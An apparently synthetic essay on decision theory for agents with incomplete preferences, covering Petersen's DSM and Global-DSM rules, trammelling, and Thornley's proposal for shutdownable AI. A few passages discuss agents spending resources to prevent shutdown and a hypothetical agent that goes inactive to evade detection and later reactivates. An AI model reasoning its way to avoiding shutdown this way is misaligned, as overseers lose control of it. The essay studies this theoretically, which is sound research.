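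The first reason concerns what is likely rather than what is rational. If nothing prevents an agent from following DSM, a designer can try to build one that does, whatever philosophers conclude about sunk costs. But Petersen's theorems concern agents that already follow the rule, and they do not show that training would produce such an agent. An agent could get the same protection by acquiring complete and transitive preferences. If it ranked B above A−, it would refuse A− in the single-souring pump without keeping any record of what it had declined. Training that only penalised bad endings would not by itself favour agents that remember declined options over agents with complete and transitive preferences.

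Thornley has also acknowledged that an agent with gaps may have no reason to preserve them. An agent that prefers x to y will usually resist having that preference reversed, because it would later choose y and so do worse by its present standards. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for x, because its present preferences already allow it to choose x every time. Thornley called this a serious limitation and suggested that training might have to give the agent a separate goal of keeping its current pattern of preferences.

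## Do these rules complete preferences when outcomes are certain?

DSM protects an agent with preferential gaps from the money pumps, but the trammelling concern is that it does so by closing the gaps the designer wanted it to keep. In a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that they wrote together, Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this does not happen when the agent knows in advance which choices it will face.

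### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

Petersen and Chen use a distinction from Bradley. An option is *permissible* if the rule allows the agent to take it, *mandatory* if the rule allows nothing else, and *chosen* if the agent actually takes it. Someone offered one of two ten-dollar notes, and indifferent between them, will choose one, but neither is mandatory. Neither option is mandatory for an agent with a gap between A and B either, so if it takes B, an observer learns that B was permissible but not that A was forbidden.

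Petersen and Chen give the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. They see no problem in this, because the mule could have set off either way and is now carrying out the plan it picked.

At the start of the single-souring pump, DSM permits A and B. After the swap it permits only B, so the number of permissible outcomes has fallen from two to one. Petersen and Chen reply that A− was never permissible, and the agent lost A only by moving away from it. Their point can be stated formally. Let M be the set of outcomes that are permissible at the start, and let R(n) be the set of outcomes the agent can still reach from choice point n. Petersen's Proposition 2 implies that, if the agent has followed DSM so far, the permissible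 outcomes at n are

P(n) = M ∩ R(n).

In the pump, M is {A, B}. After the swap, R(n) is {B, A−}, so B is the only member of M the agent can still reach. An outcome that was permissible at the start stays permissible as long as the agent can reach it.

Petersen and Chen accept that an observer can now predict the agent's behaviour from a completion of its preferences. They describe this completion as the only one left, but two of the five completions of its preferences over A, A− and B fit an agent that gives up A and keeps B. One ranks B above A, and the other ranks them equally.

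Whether the agent has been trammelled depends on what one compares P(n) with. Petersen compares it with the set at the start. One could instead compare it with what the agent may do if offered B or A− with no earlier choices. It may then take either, so by this comparison the gap between B and A− closes for the rest of the sequence. Both comparisons describe the same behaviour, so the disagreement is about whether to call it trammelling.

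If preferences are transitive, no rule could leave the agent more freedom without letting it end up with something worse than it could have had, because M already contains every reachable outcome to which the agent prefers no other reachable outcome. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

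### Can one complete ranking predict the same choices?

On a single menu, a complete ranking can permit the same choices that are open to an agent with gaps in its preferences. From the menu {A, A+, B}, for example, such an agent may choose A+ or B. A complete ranking that ties A+ and B above A permits the same two choices.

Petersen shows that this ranking fails on a second menu, {A+, B, B+}, where B+ is a slightly better version of B and there are gaps between B+ and the A options. The agent may take either A+ or B+. But a ranking that places A+ level with B must place B+ above A+, which wrongly implies that the agent will always take B+.

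No other complete ranking permits all of these choices either. A ranking permits both A+ and B from the first menu only if it ranks them equally, and both A+ and B+ from the second menu only if it ranks those two equally. It would then have to rank B and B+ equally, but the agent prefers B+ to B.

Wentworth and Lorell accept this reasoning even though they doubt that gaps will last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they describe someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either one. If having no preference meant indifference, a utility function would have to give all three pizzas the same value, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

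The menu test compares what the agent may do on each menu, but an observer sees only what it does. Suppose an observer sees one pick from each menu, as two separate decisions. There are four possible results:

- If the agent takes A+ both times, the ranking A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B fits.
- If it takes A+ and then B+, the ranking B+ ≻ A+ ≻ B ≻ A fits.
- If it takes B and then B+, the ranking B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A fits.
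- If it takes B and then A+, no complete and transitive ranking fits. B would have to be at least as good as A+, and A+ at least as good as B+, although B+ is better than B.

An agent that settles gaps by tossing a fair coin gives the revealing result a quarter of the time. If the observer repeats both menus five times, the chance of seeing B at least once from the first and A+ at least once from the second is about 94%. But an agent that always settles gaps in favour of the B options never gives the revealing result. Thornley therefore separates the *decision rule*, which determines which options are permissible, from a *tiebreaker rule*, which picks one of them. Two agents with the same gaps and decision rule can behave differently if their tiebreakers differ.

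Testing is harder when the observer cannot choose the menus. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, written with Daniel Cajueiro, Ribeiro (2025) finds that in this case it becomes computationally hard to check whether choices fit the maximisation of a preference if completeness is not assumed. A developer testing an AI system, however, can choose the menus.

### When the agent keeps both things it picks

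The menu test treats each choice as a separate decision. Petersen also gives an example in which two choices belong to one known sequence and the agent keeps what it picks each time. Suppose A is a concert ticket, A+ a ticket for a better seat, B a meal, and B+ the same meal with dessert. The agent first picks from {A, B+} and then from {A+, B}, so it can end up with any of four pairs.

Petersen compares pairs by matching their items one to one. The agent likes one pair at least as much as another if, under some matching, each item in the first is at least as good as the item it is matched with in the second. The order in which the agent received the items doesn't matter.

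| Pair | Permissible under DSM? | A complete ranking of single items that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (A, A+) | Yes | A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B |
| (B+, A+) | Yes | B+ ≻ A+ ≻ B ≻ A |
| (B+, B) | Yes | B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A |
| (A, B) | No | None |

DSM forbids ending with the plain ticket and the plain meal (A, B) because the agent could have had the meal with dessert and the ticket with the better seat (B+, A+), and each of these is better than its plain version. The agent has no preference between any other two of the pairs because they contain different numbers of tickets. Every way of matching their items therefore compares at least one ticket with a meal, and the agent has a gap between any ticket and any meal.

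Each of the three permissible pairs fits some completion of the agent's preferences over single items, but no completion permits all three. A completion that permits both A and B+ at the first choice must rank them equally. Since A+ ranks above A and B+ ranks above B, A+ would then rank above B, and the agent would have to take A+ at the second choice. But the agent may in fact take B+ and then B.

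The second choice therefore depends on the first. If the agent took B+, it may add either A+ or B. If it took A, it must add A+, even though it has a gap between A+ and B and could take either if that were its only choice. The first choice limits the second because both picks are part of the final outcome. This case involves no chance event, but chance can also link choices, as when a coin toss decides which of two choices the agent will face.

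This dependence changes what an observer can learn from the menu test. In that test, only the combination of B from {A, A+, B} and A+ from {A+, B, B+} showed that the agent's preferences were incomplete. But if the agent knows that both menus are coming and that it will keep what it takes from each, it could take A+ from the first and B+ from the second, which is better than B and A+. DSM therefore forbids the combination that would show the incompleteness.

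The same is true of longer series of picks, provided that the agent knows every menu in advance, keeps everything it picks, and cannot change later menus by its earlier picks. If no completion of its preferences fits its picks, then by Bossert and Suzumura's result the picks and preferences together form a cycle that contains a strict preference. On each menu in that cycle, the agent could have taken the item it passed over instead of the one it picked. Every item gained would be at least as good as an item given up, and at least one would be better. Because the agent could have had a better collection, DSM forbids the original picks. Any series of picks that DSM permits therefore fits at least one completion.

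### Has the agent completed its preferences at the start?

Wentworth's main objection to Petersen and Chen is that their argument only moves trammelling to time zero. As he understands DSM, the agent picks one of the permissible plans when it is switched on, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that match the plan. Wentworth does not think it helps that nobody knows beforehand which completion it will be. He compares this to saying that an agent whose preferences become complete over time avoids trammelling just because nobody can predict what they will become.

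Petersen replies that even if the agent chooses its whole plan at time zero, this is like any choice from a single menu and does not show that the agent prefers the plan it chose to the other permissible ones. The set of permissible plans is the same before and after the choice, so Petersen concludes that nothing has been trammelled at time zero either.

Wentworth and Petersen are each right about part of the behaviour. The picks an agent with transitive preferences makes in one known series fit some completion, as Wentworth expects. But if someone reset the agent and ran it through the same series again, its picks might fit a different completion. In the example with tickets and meals, it might end with (A, A+) the first time and (B+, B) the second, and no single ranking of the items fits both. Wentworth uses "trammelling" for what happens within one run, while Petersen uses it for a loss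 of options across the possible runs.

Psychologists have described a similar pattern in people, called *coherent arbitrariness*, in which a person's first valuation of something may be arbitrary but later valuations are consistent with it. *Choices without preferences* (2025) interprets this pattern, and the sunk cost effect, as rational decision making with incomplete preferences. On this interpretation, later consistency does not show that the person's preferences were complete when they made the first choice.

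Thornley concedes more to Wentworth than Petersen does. He says that resolute agents with incomplete preferences get trammelled in money pumps, because they act as if they had completed their preferences. In the single-souring pump, an observer can treat the agent as indifferent between A and B and as preferring both to A−. The observer can do this for any known decision tree by ranking all the maximal outcomes equally at the top and everything else below them. The resulting complete ranking permits exactly the outcomes that the agent's rule permits.

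Thornley's construction is consistent with the menu test because the observer needs a new ranking for each tree. The ranking must tie A+ with B for {A, A+, B}, and A+ with B+ for {A+, B, B+}. The construction also works for the tickets and meals, but only as a ranking of whole pairs, with three pairs tied at the top. No ranking of the single items would produce this ranking of pairs.

| What the observer tries to explain | Can one complete ranking explain it? |
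| --- | --- |
| The agent's picks in one known series | Yes |
| Everything the agent may do in one known tree | Yes, if it ranks whole outcomes |
| Everything the agent may do on several separate menus | Not always |

Thornley also points out that an agent in a money pump need only reliably take B over A−, which is just one of the ways it would act if it preferred B. People who prefer one thing to another will usually also give up a little to improve their chances of getting it. Thornley leaves open whether an agent that takes B over A− because of its history would do this too. If it would not, its behaviour does not amount to an ordinary preference for B.

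Wentworth also doubted the examples because small decision trees leave out most of the trades an agent might meet in a larger world. Petersen replies that his results assume nothing about the size or complexity of the tree. That answers the doubt as it applies to the theorems, but a larger tree can still give an agent fewer permissible outcomes. For example, if the agent can reach something it prefers to both A and B, neither is permissible any longer. The same would be true if its preferences were complete.

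### What the agent's choices reveal

Wentworth later put his objection in terms of *revealed preferences*, the preferences an observer infers from an agent's choices. These might differ from the preferences DSM takes as its input, and Wentworth cares about the revealed ones for the shutdown problem.

Wentworth's test gives the agent repeated chances to spend resources on causing or preventing the pressing of its shutdown button. A designer wants the agent to decline these chances, but to spend resources on getting better outcomes both when the button is pressed and when it is not. Suppose nobody presses the button in outcome A or in the better outcome A+, and somebody presses it in outcome B. The agent should spend resources to move from A to A+, but not to move between B and either of them. Given enough such chances, no complete ranking can explain this behaviour. Wentworth concludes that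 solving the shutdown problem requires a gap in the agent's revealed preferences, and he asks whether a capable agent that follows DSM would have one.

Petersen first answered that choices settle very little about preferences. Someone who takes A rather than B may prefer A, be indifferent, or have a gap. When outcomes are uncertain, the choice also depends on the person's beliefs. An observed choice may therefore show that there is a gap, show that there is none, or show neither. Wentworth replied that the behaviour he had described is detailed enough to settle the question. Petersen broadly agreed, since Thornley's theorems point to the same conclusion. If complete preferences and usefulness together rule out shutdownability, then an agent that is both useful and shutdownable must have incomplete preferences.

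Economists also distinguish the preferences people have from those their choices reveal. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) contrasts psychological preference, which is naturally taken to be incomplete, with revealed preference, which is not. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe an agent with two relations. The first contains the comparisons the agent finds easy, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The second comes from the agent's choices between pairs of options, and is complete but may be intransitive. An agent that must choose between two options always takes one, so the record of its pairwise choices is complete. Gaps in its preferences show up instead as intransitive choices across several pairs, or in what the agent refuses to pay for.

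In an exchange with Thornley, Wentworth also distinguished the rule the agent uses from the rule an observer assumes when inferring its preferences. A designer can choose only the first, so giving the agent a rule that tolerates gaps in its preferences doesn't guarantee that an observer will infer any from its behaviour.

DSM alone does not pass Wentworth's test, even when outcomes are certain. Suppose the agent will end up with A unless it gives something up to switch to B, which would leave it with B−. The agent has a preferential gap between A and B−, so DSM permits the switch but does not require it. Wentworth wants an agent that never makes this switch.

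A tiebreaker could determine what the agent does here. Thornley describes an agent that keeps what it has whenever that is permissible and otherwise picks at random. This agent would keep A rather than pay for B−. Unlike an agent that refuses every trade it does not strictly prefer, it would also get past A in the single-sweetening pump. It applies DSM before the tiebreaker, and DSM rules out A, so the agent goes on to B and keeps it.

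Wentworth and Petersen partly misunderstood each other because they had different tiebreakers in mind. Wentworth normally takes "no preference" to mean that the agent will not trade either option for the other, while Petersen takes it to mean that the agent may pick either. Petersen uses arbitrary choice only as a sign that several options are permissible, and he agrees that an agent that picked arbitrarily between having its button pressed and keeping it unpressed would not be safe. Thornley's proposal therefore adds further requirements, chiefly Timestep Dominance, a principle for choosing between lotteries. Petersen said in this exchange that he had not yet formally characterised an agent that satisfies both DSM and those requirements, so how such an agent would behave remains an open question, whatever "trammelling" means.

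### Going through B to reach A+

Another commenter on Petersen's article argued that, in the single-sweetening pump, DSM requires an agent that foresees the chance to get A+ to take B rather than A at the first choice. The commenter saw this as trammelling, since the agent reliably takes one of two options that it cannot compare.

Petersen answered that DSM permits the agent to end with either A+ or B, so neither is mandatory. The commenter replied that the agent is still forced to choose B at the first step. The two agree about what the agent does, since Petersen is talking about the final outcome and the commenter about the first step.

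The forced step does not show that the agent has filled a gap in its preferences. Every completion of those preferences ranks A+ above A, so an agent with any of these completions would also pass up A. Even an agent that ranked A+ first, A second and B last would take B in order to trade it for A+. Inferring from this step that the agent prefers B to A would be as wrong for that agent as for one with gaps.

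The commenter's worry about shutdown is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent whose shutdown button is unpressed can reach a better unpressed state by passing through a pressed one. For example, it might go inactive to avoid detection after arranging to reactivate itself later. If it refuses because it cannot compare the pressed and unpressed states along the way, it passes up a sure gain. If it goes ahead, it behaves like a committee whose members have struck a bargain. The commenter also considered an agent that settles gaps in its preferences by returning to the kind of state it started in. If its button started unpressed, this agent would aim for the best unpressed state it could foresee, and might prevent the button from being pressed along the way.

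DSM does not rule this out. It compares final outcomes, which in Thornley's proposal are whole trajectories. A trajectory in which the agent goes inactive and later reactivates is one outcome, and if the agent prefers it to every alternative, DSM requires the agent to bring it about. A gap between two trajectories gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other, but it does not make every step towards either of them harmless. This part of the dispute is about the agent's behaviour, which depends on the trajectories it can compare and the other principles it follows.

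The same commenter took up Wentworth's idea that an agent with gaps in its preferences would precommit to act as the bargaining committee does. An agent need not be a literal committee to notice that it could trade one completion of its preferences against another. Petersen asked for an example in which the agent itself, rather than a member of the committee, strictly prefers committing this way to following DSM. No such example exists for an agent with transitive preferences when outcomes are certain, because the agent doesn't prefer any other outcome it could have reached to the one DSM gives it.

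The commenter answered that an agent following DSM cannot improve its position because it is already trammelled. Comparing the agent with Wentworth and Lorell's committee in the single-sweetening pump partly supports this. The committee strikes a bargain that ranks A+ first, B second and A last, and both the committee and the agent pass up A. But the committee must then trade B for A+, while the agent may do so or keep B. DSM therefore secures the gain that motivates the bargain without ranking A+ against B.

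### Why not build an agent with complete preferences?

Some critics grant that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences and still avoid exploitation, but doubt that the gaps are worth having. One commenter observed that if a complete ranking can always explain an agent's decision after the event, a designer could build an agent with that ranking instead. Another claimed more generally that for any interesting and capable agent with incomplete preferences, there could be a similarly powerful agent with complete ones, which would often be simpler and more natural. The second agent would also not need a rule like DSM.

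When outcomes are certain, we can take any completion of the agent's preferences and build a second agent that maximises it. A completion keeps every strict preference, so the second agent never ends with an outcome that the first would rank below another reachable one. The second agent therefore does just as well by the first agent's standards, and it doesn't need to remember what it declined.

The two agents still behave differently. The agent that maximises the completion must settle every comparison that the agent with gaps leaves open. If its completion places B− above A, it will always accept the loss involved in moving from A to B, whereas a suitable tiebreaker can make the agent with gaps refuse. If the completion instead places A level with B, it must place A+ above B, and the agent will always leave B for A+. Thornley proposed gaps to keep the agent from having such preferences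 about when it shuts down, so an equally powerful agent with those preferences would not serve his purpose.

Petersen similarly points out that anyone can find a ranking that fits a decision once the agent has made it, but it is harder to predict what the agent will do next. A ranking fitted to the choice from {A, A+, B} gives the wrong prediction for {A+, B, B+}. The commenter who asked why a designer should not build the complete agent accepted that incomplete preferences are useful for prediction, but doubted whether they also help a designer get different behaviour. They can across several menus, but an observer might see no difference in a single run of one known series.

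The claim about simplicity is a better objection to the proposal than the claim about power. If training can produce either agent and both score equally well, a designer needs a reason to expect the one with gaps in its preferences. The commenter who made the general claim agreed that an agent following DSM might be worth building if someone needed an agent with unusual preferences, such as a total lack of concern about being shut down. He added that if DSM does not disadvantage the agent, a powerful agent that follows it will still tend to get what it prefers, which may not be what its designers want.

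## When options appear that the agent did not foresee

Petersen and Chen's defence of DSM assumes that the agent knows from the start which options it might face. They can then say that A− was never permissible, because the agent ruled it out when it first compared its plans. But an agent may come across an option it had never thought of and so could not have ruled out. Petersen treats this case separately in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and accepts that trammelling can occur in it.

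### Chance events and discoveries

An agent can plan for any chance event it has conceived of, however improbable. *Awareness growth* is the discovery of an option that the agent had assigned no probability because it had not conceived of it. No plan made before the discovery covers that option. A cautious agent might set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but it could not compare the unknown option with its other options until it knew what the option was.

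Some economists also distinguish unawareness from ordinary uncertainty. Evan Piermont argues that people who are unaware of some of their options show distinct patterns of preference that no model based on uncertainty, however complex, can capture. Schipper (2023), in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, observes that a player's information determines both which positions she considers possible and which game trees she is aware of. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) notes that unawareness affects planning, because players who are unaware of some future decision points are also unaware of some of their own strategies.

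Petersen compares two agents that give up A for B and then get a chance to swap B for A−. The first agent foresaw this chance. According to Petersen, all its acceptable plans lead to A or B, because it prefers A to A−. This is clearest if the offer of A− was certain to come. If the offer was only possible, a plan to accept it leads to a lottery between B and A−, and the agent need not prefer A to that lottery. The second agent thought that B was final. It chose between A and B, and now faces a new choice between B and A−. It never compared a plan that leads to A with one that leads to A−.

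### A case of trammelling

Suppose the agent that thought B was final treats the second choice as a fresh problem. It has a gap between B and A−, so it may take either, but if it takes A−, it ends with something worse than the A it declined. If it instead remembers A and refuses to end with anything worse than A, it must keep B. This rule closes the gap between B and A− for this agent, although an agent that received B as a gift could still take either.

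Petersen's Example 6 has the same structure. The agent picks one of two options it cannot compare, then discovers that it can either keep that option or switch to a third. It reliably chooses one over the other even though it cannot compare them, because only one is strongly maximal when the agent considers the old and new options together. Petersen counts this as trammelling.

The agent has still not completed its preferences. If it had discovered a chance to swap B for A+, or to get A back, it could have accepted or refused either one. A complete ranking would allow this only if it tied B with both A+ and A, which is impossible because the agent prefers A+ to A.

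A designer could avoid the trammelling by having the agent forget the options it declined whenever it discovers a new one. The agent might then end with A−, but this would not count against its preferences by Gustafsson's standard, since he requires the agent to know the whole sequence in advance. The designer might still mind the loss. Petersen chooses to prevent it and accepts that some gaps will close.

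### Global-DSM

Petersen's extended rule, *Global-DSM*, applies the memory in DSM to discoveries. Let S be the set of options the agent could reach before the discovery, N the set it can reach afterwards, and G the two sets together. As before, C picks out the strongly maximal options in a set. If the agent can keep what it holds and there are no chance events, the rule permits an option x after the discovery if and only if:

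- (i) x is in C(N); and
- (ii) there is no y in C(N) such that y is in C(G) and x is not.

In the example, S is {A, B}, N is {B, A−} and G is {A, A−, B}. The agent has a gap between B and A−, so both are in C(N). But C(G) contains only A and B, so condition (ii) removes A−.

G excludes any options the agent would have discovered by choosing differently at the start. Petersen leaves those options out because the agent cannot reach them and because including them would sometimes leave the rule undefined.

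An agent that follows Global-DSM can still regret a choice. In the single-sweetening pump, if the agent does not know that B leads to A+, it may take A and later learn that it could have had A+. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between A and B can make the same mistake, so he attributes the mistake to ignorance rather than to incomplete preferences.

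If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can keep what it holds, Global-DSM prevents it from ending up with anything worse than an option it declined. Suppose it chose B from S. If nothing in N is better than B, let m be B. Otherwise, let m be an option in N that is better than B and not worse than any other option in N. If a declined option were better than m, it would also be better than B, and the agent would not have chosen B. So m is in C(G), and condition (ii) removes any option that is worse than a declined one.

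This argument fails without transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. It chooses Z over X, then discovers it can swap Z for Y. If it swaps, it ends up with Y, which is worse than the X it declined, and if it refuses, it keeps Z, which is worse than the Y it could have. Petersen uses such a case (Example 5) to explain why he assumes transitive preferences in his later results on awareness growth.

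### Which choices stay open

Some discoveries reveal only new routes to familiar options. By Proposition 7, these discoveries cause no trammelling if there are no chance events. If the agent was permitted to choose either of two options before the discovery and can still reach both, it may still choose either. Suppose it knows about A, A− and B, takes B, and then finds that it can swap B for A or A−. As at the start, it may choose A or B but not A−. The proof again relies on Set Contraction.

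Proposition 8 covers discoveries that bring new options. Given transitive preferences and no chance events, the agent may choose freely among the available options if it has gaps between all of them and does not prefer any other option to any of them. These options all satisfy condition (i) because the agent prefers none of them to another, and condition (ii) because it prefers nothing in G to any of them. Options outside G have no effect on either condition, so the choice stays open even if the agent would prefer an option that it has not declined and cannot reach now.

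To count how many options are sure to stay open, Petersen sorts them into *comparability classes*. The agent can compare any two options in the same class, but has a gap between any two options from different classes. Proposition 9 says that, however the agent's awareness grows, at least as many options stay open as there are classes. The proof idea is as follows:

1. Take the best option in each class, or all the best ones if several tie.
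2. Suppose the agent can choose among these, and Global-DSM forbids one of them, x.
3. Condition (i) cannot be the reason, because the agent does not prefer any of the others to x.
4. If condition (ii) were the reason, G would have to contain an option that the agent prefers to x. The agent can compare that option with x, so it belongs to the same class. But x is a best option in its class, so no such option exists.
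5. The rule therefore permits all the best options, and each class supplies at least one.

A corollary is that if several of these best options are available in a particular choice, the agent may choose among at least that many options.

### An example with three classes

Suppose there are three classes, each with three ranked options: A+ ≻ A ≻ A−, B+ ≻ B ≻ B− and C+ ≻ C ≻ C−. The agent first knows only about A+, B and C. It may take any of them, and it takes B. It then discovers that it can swap B for another option.

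| Option offered for B | Best declined option in the same class | What Global-DSM permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A+ | A+ | Keep B or swap |
| A | A+ | Keep B |
| A− | A+ | Keep B |
| C+ | C | Keep B or swap |
| C | C | Keep B or swap |
| C− | C | Keep B |

An agent that started with B and had declined nothing could accept or refuse any of these six offers. The agent here has declined A+ and C, so it must refuse three of them. It must also accept B+ and refuse B−, but only because of its ordinary preferences.

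Proposition 9 guarantees that the choices between A+ and B+, A+ and C+, and B+ and C+ stay open whatever the agent has declined. The choice in any of the other 24 pairs of options from different classes can close. In each of these pairs, at least one option is not the best in its class. If the agent declines the best option in that class for the other member of the pair, and then discovers the lower option, it must refuse the lower one.

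No single history closes all 24. Suppose the agent gives up A+ and C+ for B+, then learns it must exchange B+ for either A or C. It has declined A+, which is better than A, and C+, which is better than C, so neither A nor C is in C(G). Condition (ii) therefore removes neither, and the agent may take either.

### How much the bound protects

Petersen's discussion describes trammelling as bounded above by the number of comparability classes. This is misleading, because Proposition 9 sets a minimum on how many options stay open, not a maximum on how many gaps can close. If each of the three classes had ten ranked options instead of three, there would be 300 pairs across classes. The proposition would still protect only three of them, and some history could close each of the other 297.

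The discussion cites Proposition 10 for the bound, but the post's numbered propositions end at 9. The bound was Proposition 10 in an earlier edition of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, where Proposition 8 was a separate result about opportunism under awareness growth. The current edition no longer numbers that result, so the bound is now Proposition 9. Petersen refers readers to a later paper for exact statements and proofs of his results other than those on trammelling.

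Petersen illustrates the bound by describing each option as a pair (s, c). The agent can compare only options with the same s, and among those it prefers a larger c. For each s, the option with the largest c stays open. In his exchange with Wentworth, Petersen said this made him optimistic about Thornley's proposal, because the agent keeps gaps where designers want them. But Thornley wants gaps between trajectories of different lengths in general, not just between the best trajectory of each length, and an agent may rarely get to choose between the best ones.

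The options the agent declines over time determine what happens to the other gaps. Petersen defines Global-DSM for a single discovery, but it extends naturally to a series if the agent compares each new option with everything it has declined so far. The best declined option in each class then sets a minimum standard for later offers from that class, and this standard can rise but never fall.

Suppose an agent holding B receives a hundred unforeseen offers from class A, one at a time, and happens to decline them all. If the qualities of the offers are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties, the nth offer is the best so far with probability 1/n. The agent is free to accept only offers that are the best so far, which on average is about five of the hundred. It must refuse the rest, even though it has a gap between B and every option in class A.

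A class may also have no best option. The earlier edition's proof allowed classes to contain uncountably many options, but if a class contains sums of money with no upper limit, every sum in it is worse than a larger one. The first step of the proof then takes nothing from that class, so the class adds nothing to the number of protected options.

Proposition 9 also requires comparability to be transitive: if the agent can compare x with y and y with z, it must be able to compare x with z. Petersen notes that this differs from having transitive preferences. Many ordinary gaps violate it. In Aumann's example, someone may be unable to compare cocoa with an even chance of coffee or tea, but rank a lottery that almost always gives tea above both. Cocoa and the even lottery are then each comparable with the better lottery but not with each other, so the three cannot be sorted into comparability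 classes. The requirement fits Thornley's proposal better, because he wants the gap between trajectories of different lengths to remain however much better one of them becomes. Proposition 8 does not assume transitive comparability, so it can still show that particular choices stay open when Proposition 9 does not apply.

None of these three propositions covers trees with chance events. Petersen left that case out for lack of time and suspects that including it would not change his main conclusions, but he doesn't prove this. The agent would then have to compare lotteries as well as certain outcomes, and some lotteries mix options from different classes. An even chance of A+ or B−, for example, does not clearly belong with either the A options or the B options.

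## How an agent with preferential gaps can compare lotteries

A plan that includes a coin toss leads to a lottery, not to a single outcome. DSM can rule out such a plan only if the agent prefers the lottery that another plan leads to. The plans it rules out therefore depend on how the agent ranks lotteries, which its preferences over outcomes alone don't settle. An agent with a gap between A and B might prefer an even chance of A+ or B to an even chance of A or B, or it might have a gap between these two lotteries as well.

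### Independence and sets of utility functions

An agent can compare lotteries using *Independence*, an axiom of expected utility theory. Lederman states it in *Of marbles and matchsticks* for agents that neither seek nor avoid risk. Let X, Y and Z be any lotteries, let p be a probability between 0 and 1, and write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Under Independence, the agent likes X at least as much as Y if and only if it likes pX + (1 − p)Z at least as much as pY + (1 − p)Z.

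Lederman defends the axiom with two games that use the same weighted coin. One game gives X on heads and the other gives Y, while both give Z on tails. The games differ only on heads, so the agent should rank them as it ranks X and Y.

Under Independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, preserves any strict preference, indifference or gap between them. Since the agent prefers A+ to A, it must prefer ½A+ + ½B to ½A + ½B. Since it has a gap between A and B, it must also have one between ½A + ½Z and ½B + ½Z, whatever Z is.

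The usual way to satisfy Independence without completeness is to represent the agent by a set of utility functions, as Thornley's Caprice Rule does. The agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y only if X has higher expected utility under every function in the set. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, also by Lederman, notes that all such representations imply Independence.

Suppose every function in the set gives u(A) = 0 and u(A+) = 1, but the value v = u(B) varies from −1 to 2 across the set.

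| First lottery | Second lottery | Expected utility of the first minus the second | Agent's attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | A | v, from −1 to 2 | Gap |
| B | A+ | v − 1, from −2 to 1 | Gap |
| ½A+ + ½B | ½A + ½B | ½ | Prefers the first |
| 0.1A+ + 0.9B | A | 0.1 + 0.9v, from −0.8 to 1.9 | Gap |
| 0.9A+ + 0.1B | A | 0.9 + 0.1v, from 0.8 to 1.1 | Prefers the first |

The third row doesn't depend on v, because B has the same probability in both lotteries and cancels out. The functions therefore rank the two lotteries the same way, however much their values for B differ.

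### A dollar in one of two boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a problem for this way of comparing lotteries, which philosophers now call *opaque sweetening*. In the version in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, A is a skiing holiday and B is a beach holiday. A fair coin has decided which of two closed boxes holds the voucher for A, and the other box holds the voucher for B. Someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes, and the agent must choose a box without opening either. The agent prefers A+ (A with the dollar) to A and B+ (B with the dollar) to B, but has a preferential gap between either version of A and either version of B.

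| Box | If the coin landed heads | If the coin landed tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the dollar | A+ | B+ |
| Without the dollar | B | A |

Hare cautiously favours *prospectism*, on which the agent should choose the option with the best prospects, meaning the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Prospectism uses all the utility functions that fit the agent's preferences. Each ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so each gives the box with the dollar a higher expected utility, and under prospectism the agent must therefore take that box.

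The rival view permits the agent to take either box. The choice is between A+ and B if the coin landed heads, and between B+ and A if it landed tails, and the agent has no preference in either case. The agent can therefore be sure, before it chooses, that it does not prefer the contents of the box with the dollar to those of the other box.

Prospectism has the odd consequence that the agent must take the dollar only because it can't see inside the boxes. If it could, it would be free to take either one, whichever way the coin had landed. But not knowing what the boxes contain also leaves it with no reason to refuse the dollar. As *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* points out in Hare's defence, someone can cite the dollar as a reason for taking that box, but can't cite the chance of a beach holiday as a reason for taking the other, because both boxes offer the same chance of one.

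### Stochastic Dominance and Statewise Maximality

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, present the dispute as a conflict between two principles.

- *Stochastic Dominance* requires the agent to prefer G to H if two conditions hold. For every possible outcome X of either gamble, G is at least as likely as H to give something the agent likes at least as much as X. For some such outcome, G is more likely to do so.
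- *Statewise Maximality* permits the agent not to prefer G to H if it may rationally lack a preference for G's outcome over H's outcome in every state of the world.

Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to take the dollar, whereas Statewise Maximality lets it choose either box. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance, though they doubt that incomplete preferences are rational.

They first consider an argument that the agent need not prefer the box with the dollar, because it may defer to a version of itself that knows how the coin landed, and that version would not prefer that box. They reply that deference of this kind fails in simpler cases. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed should be indifferent between them, even though a fully informed agent would not be.

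Another argument for Statewise Maximality is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they produce. Miriam Schoenfield argues on this basis that a decision theory should not require an agent to take the dollar when the agent knows that doing so will not bring about anything more valuable. Francis and Gustafsson agree that outcomes are what matter, but think the agent should count the considerations that favour each outcome, not just its overall preferences between them. Suppose one box holds a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and the other a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. Each box offers the same chance of fulfilment, and the box with the dollar offers a little more money on average, so nothing the agent cares about favours the other box.

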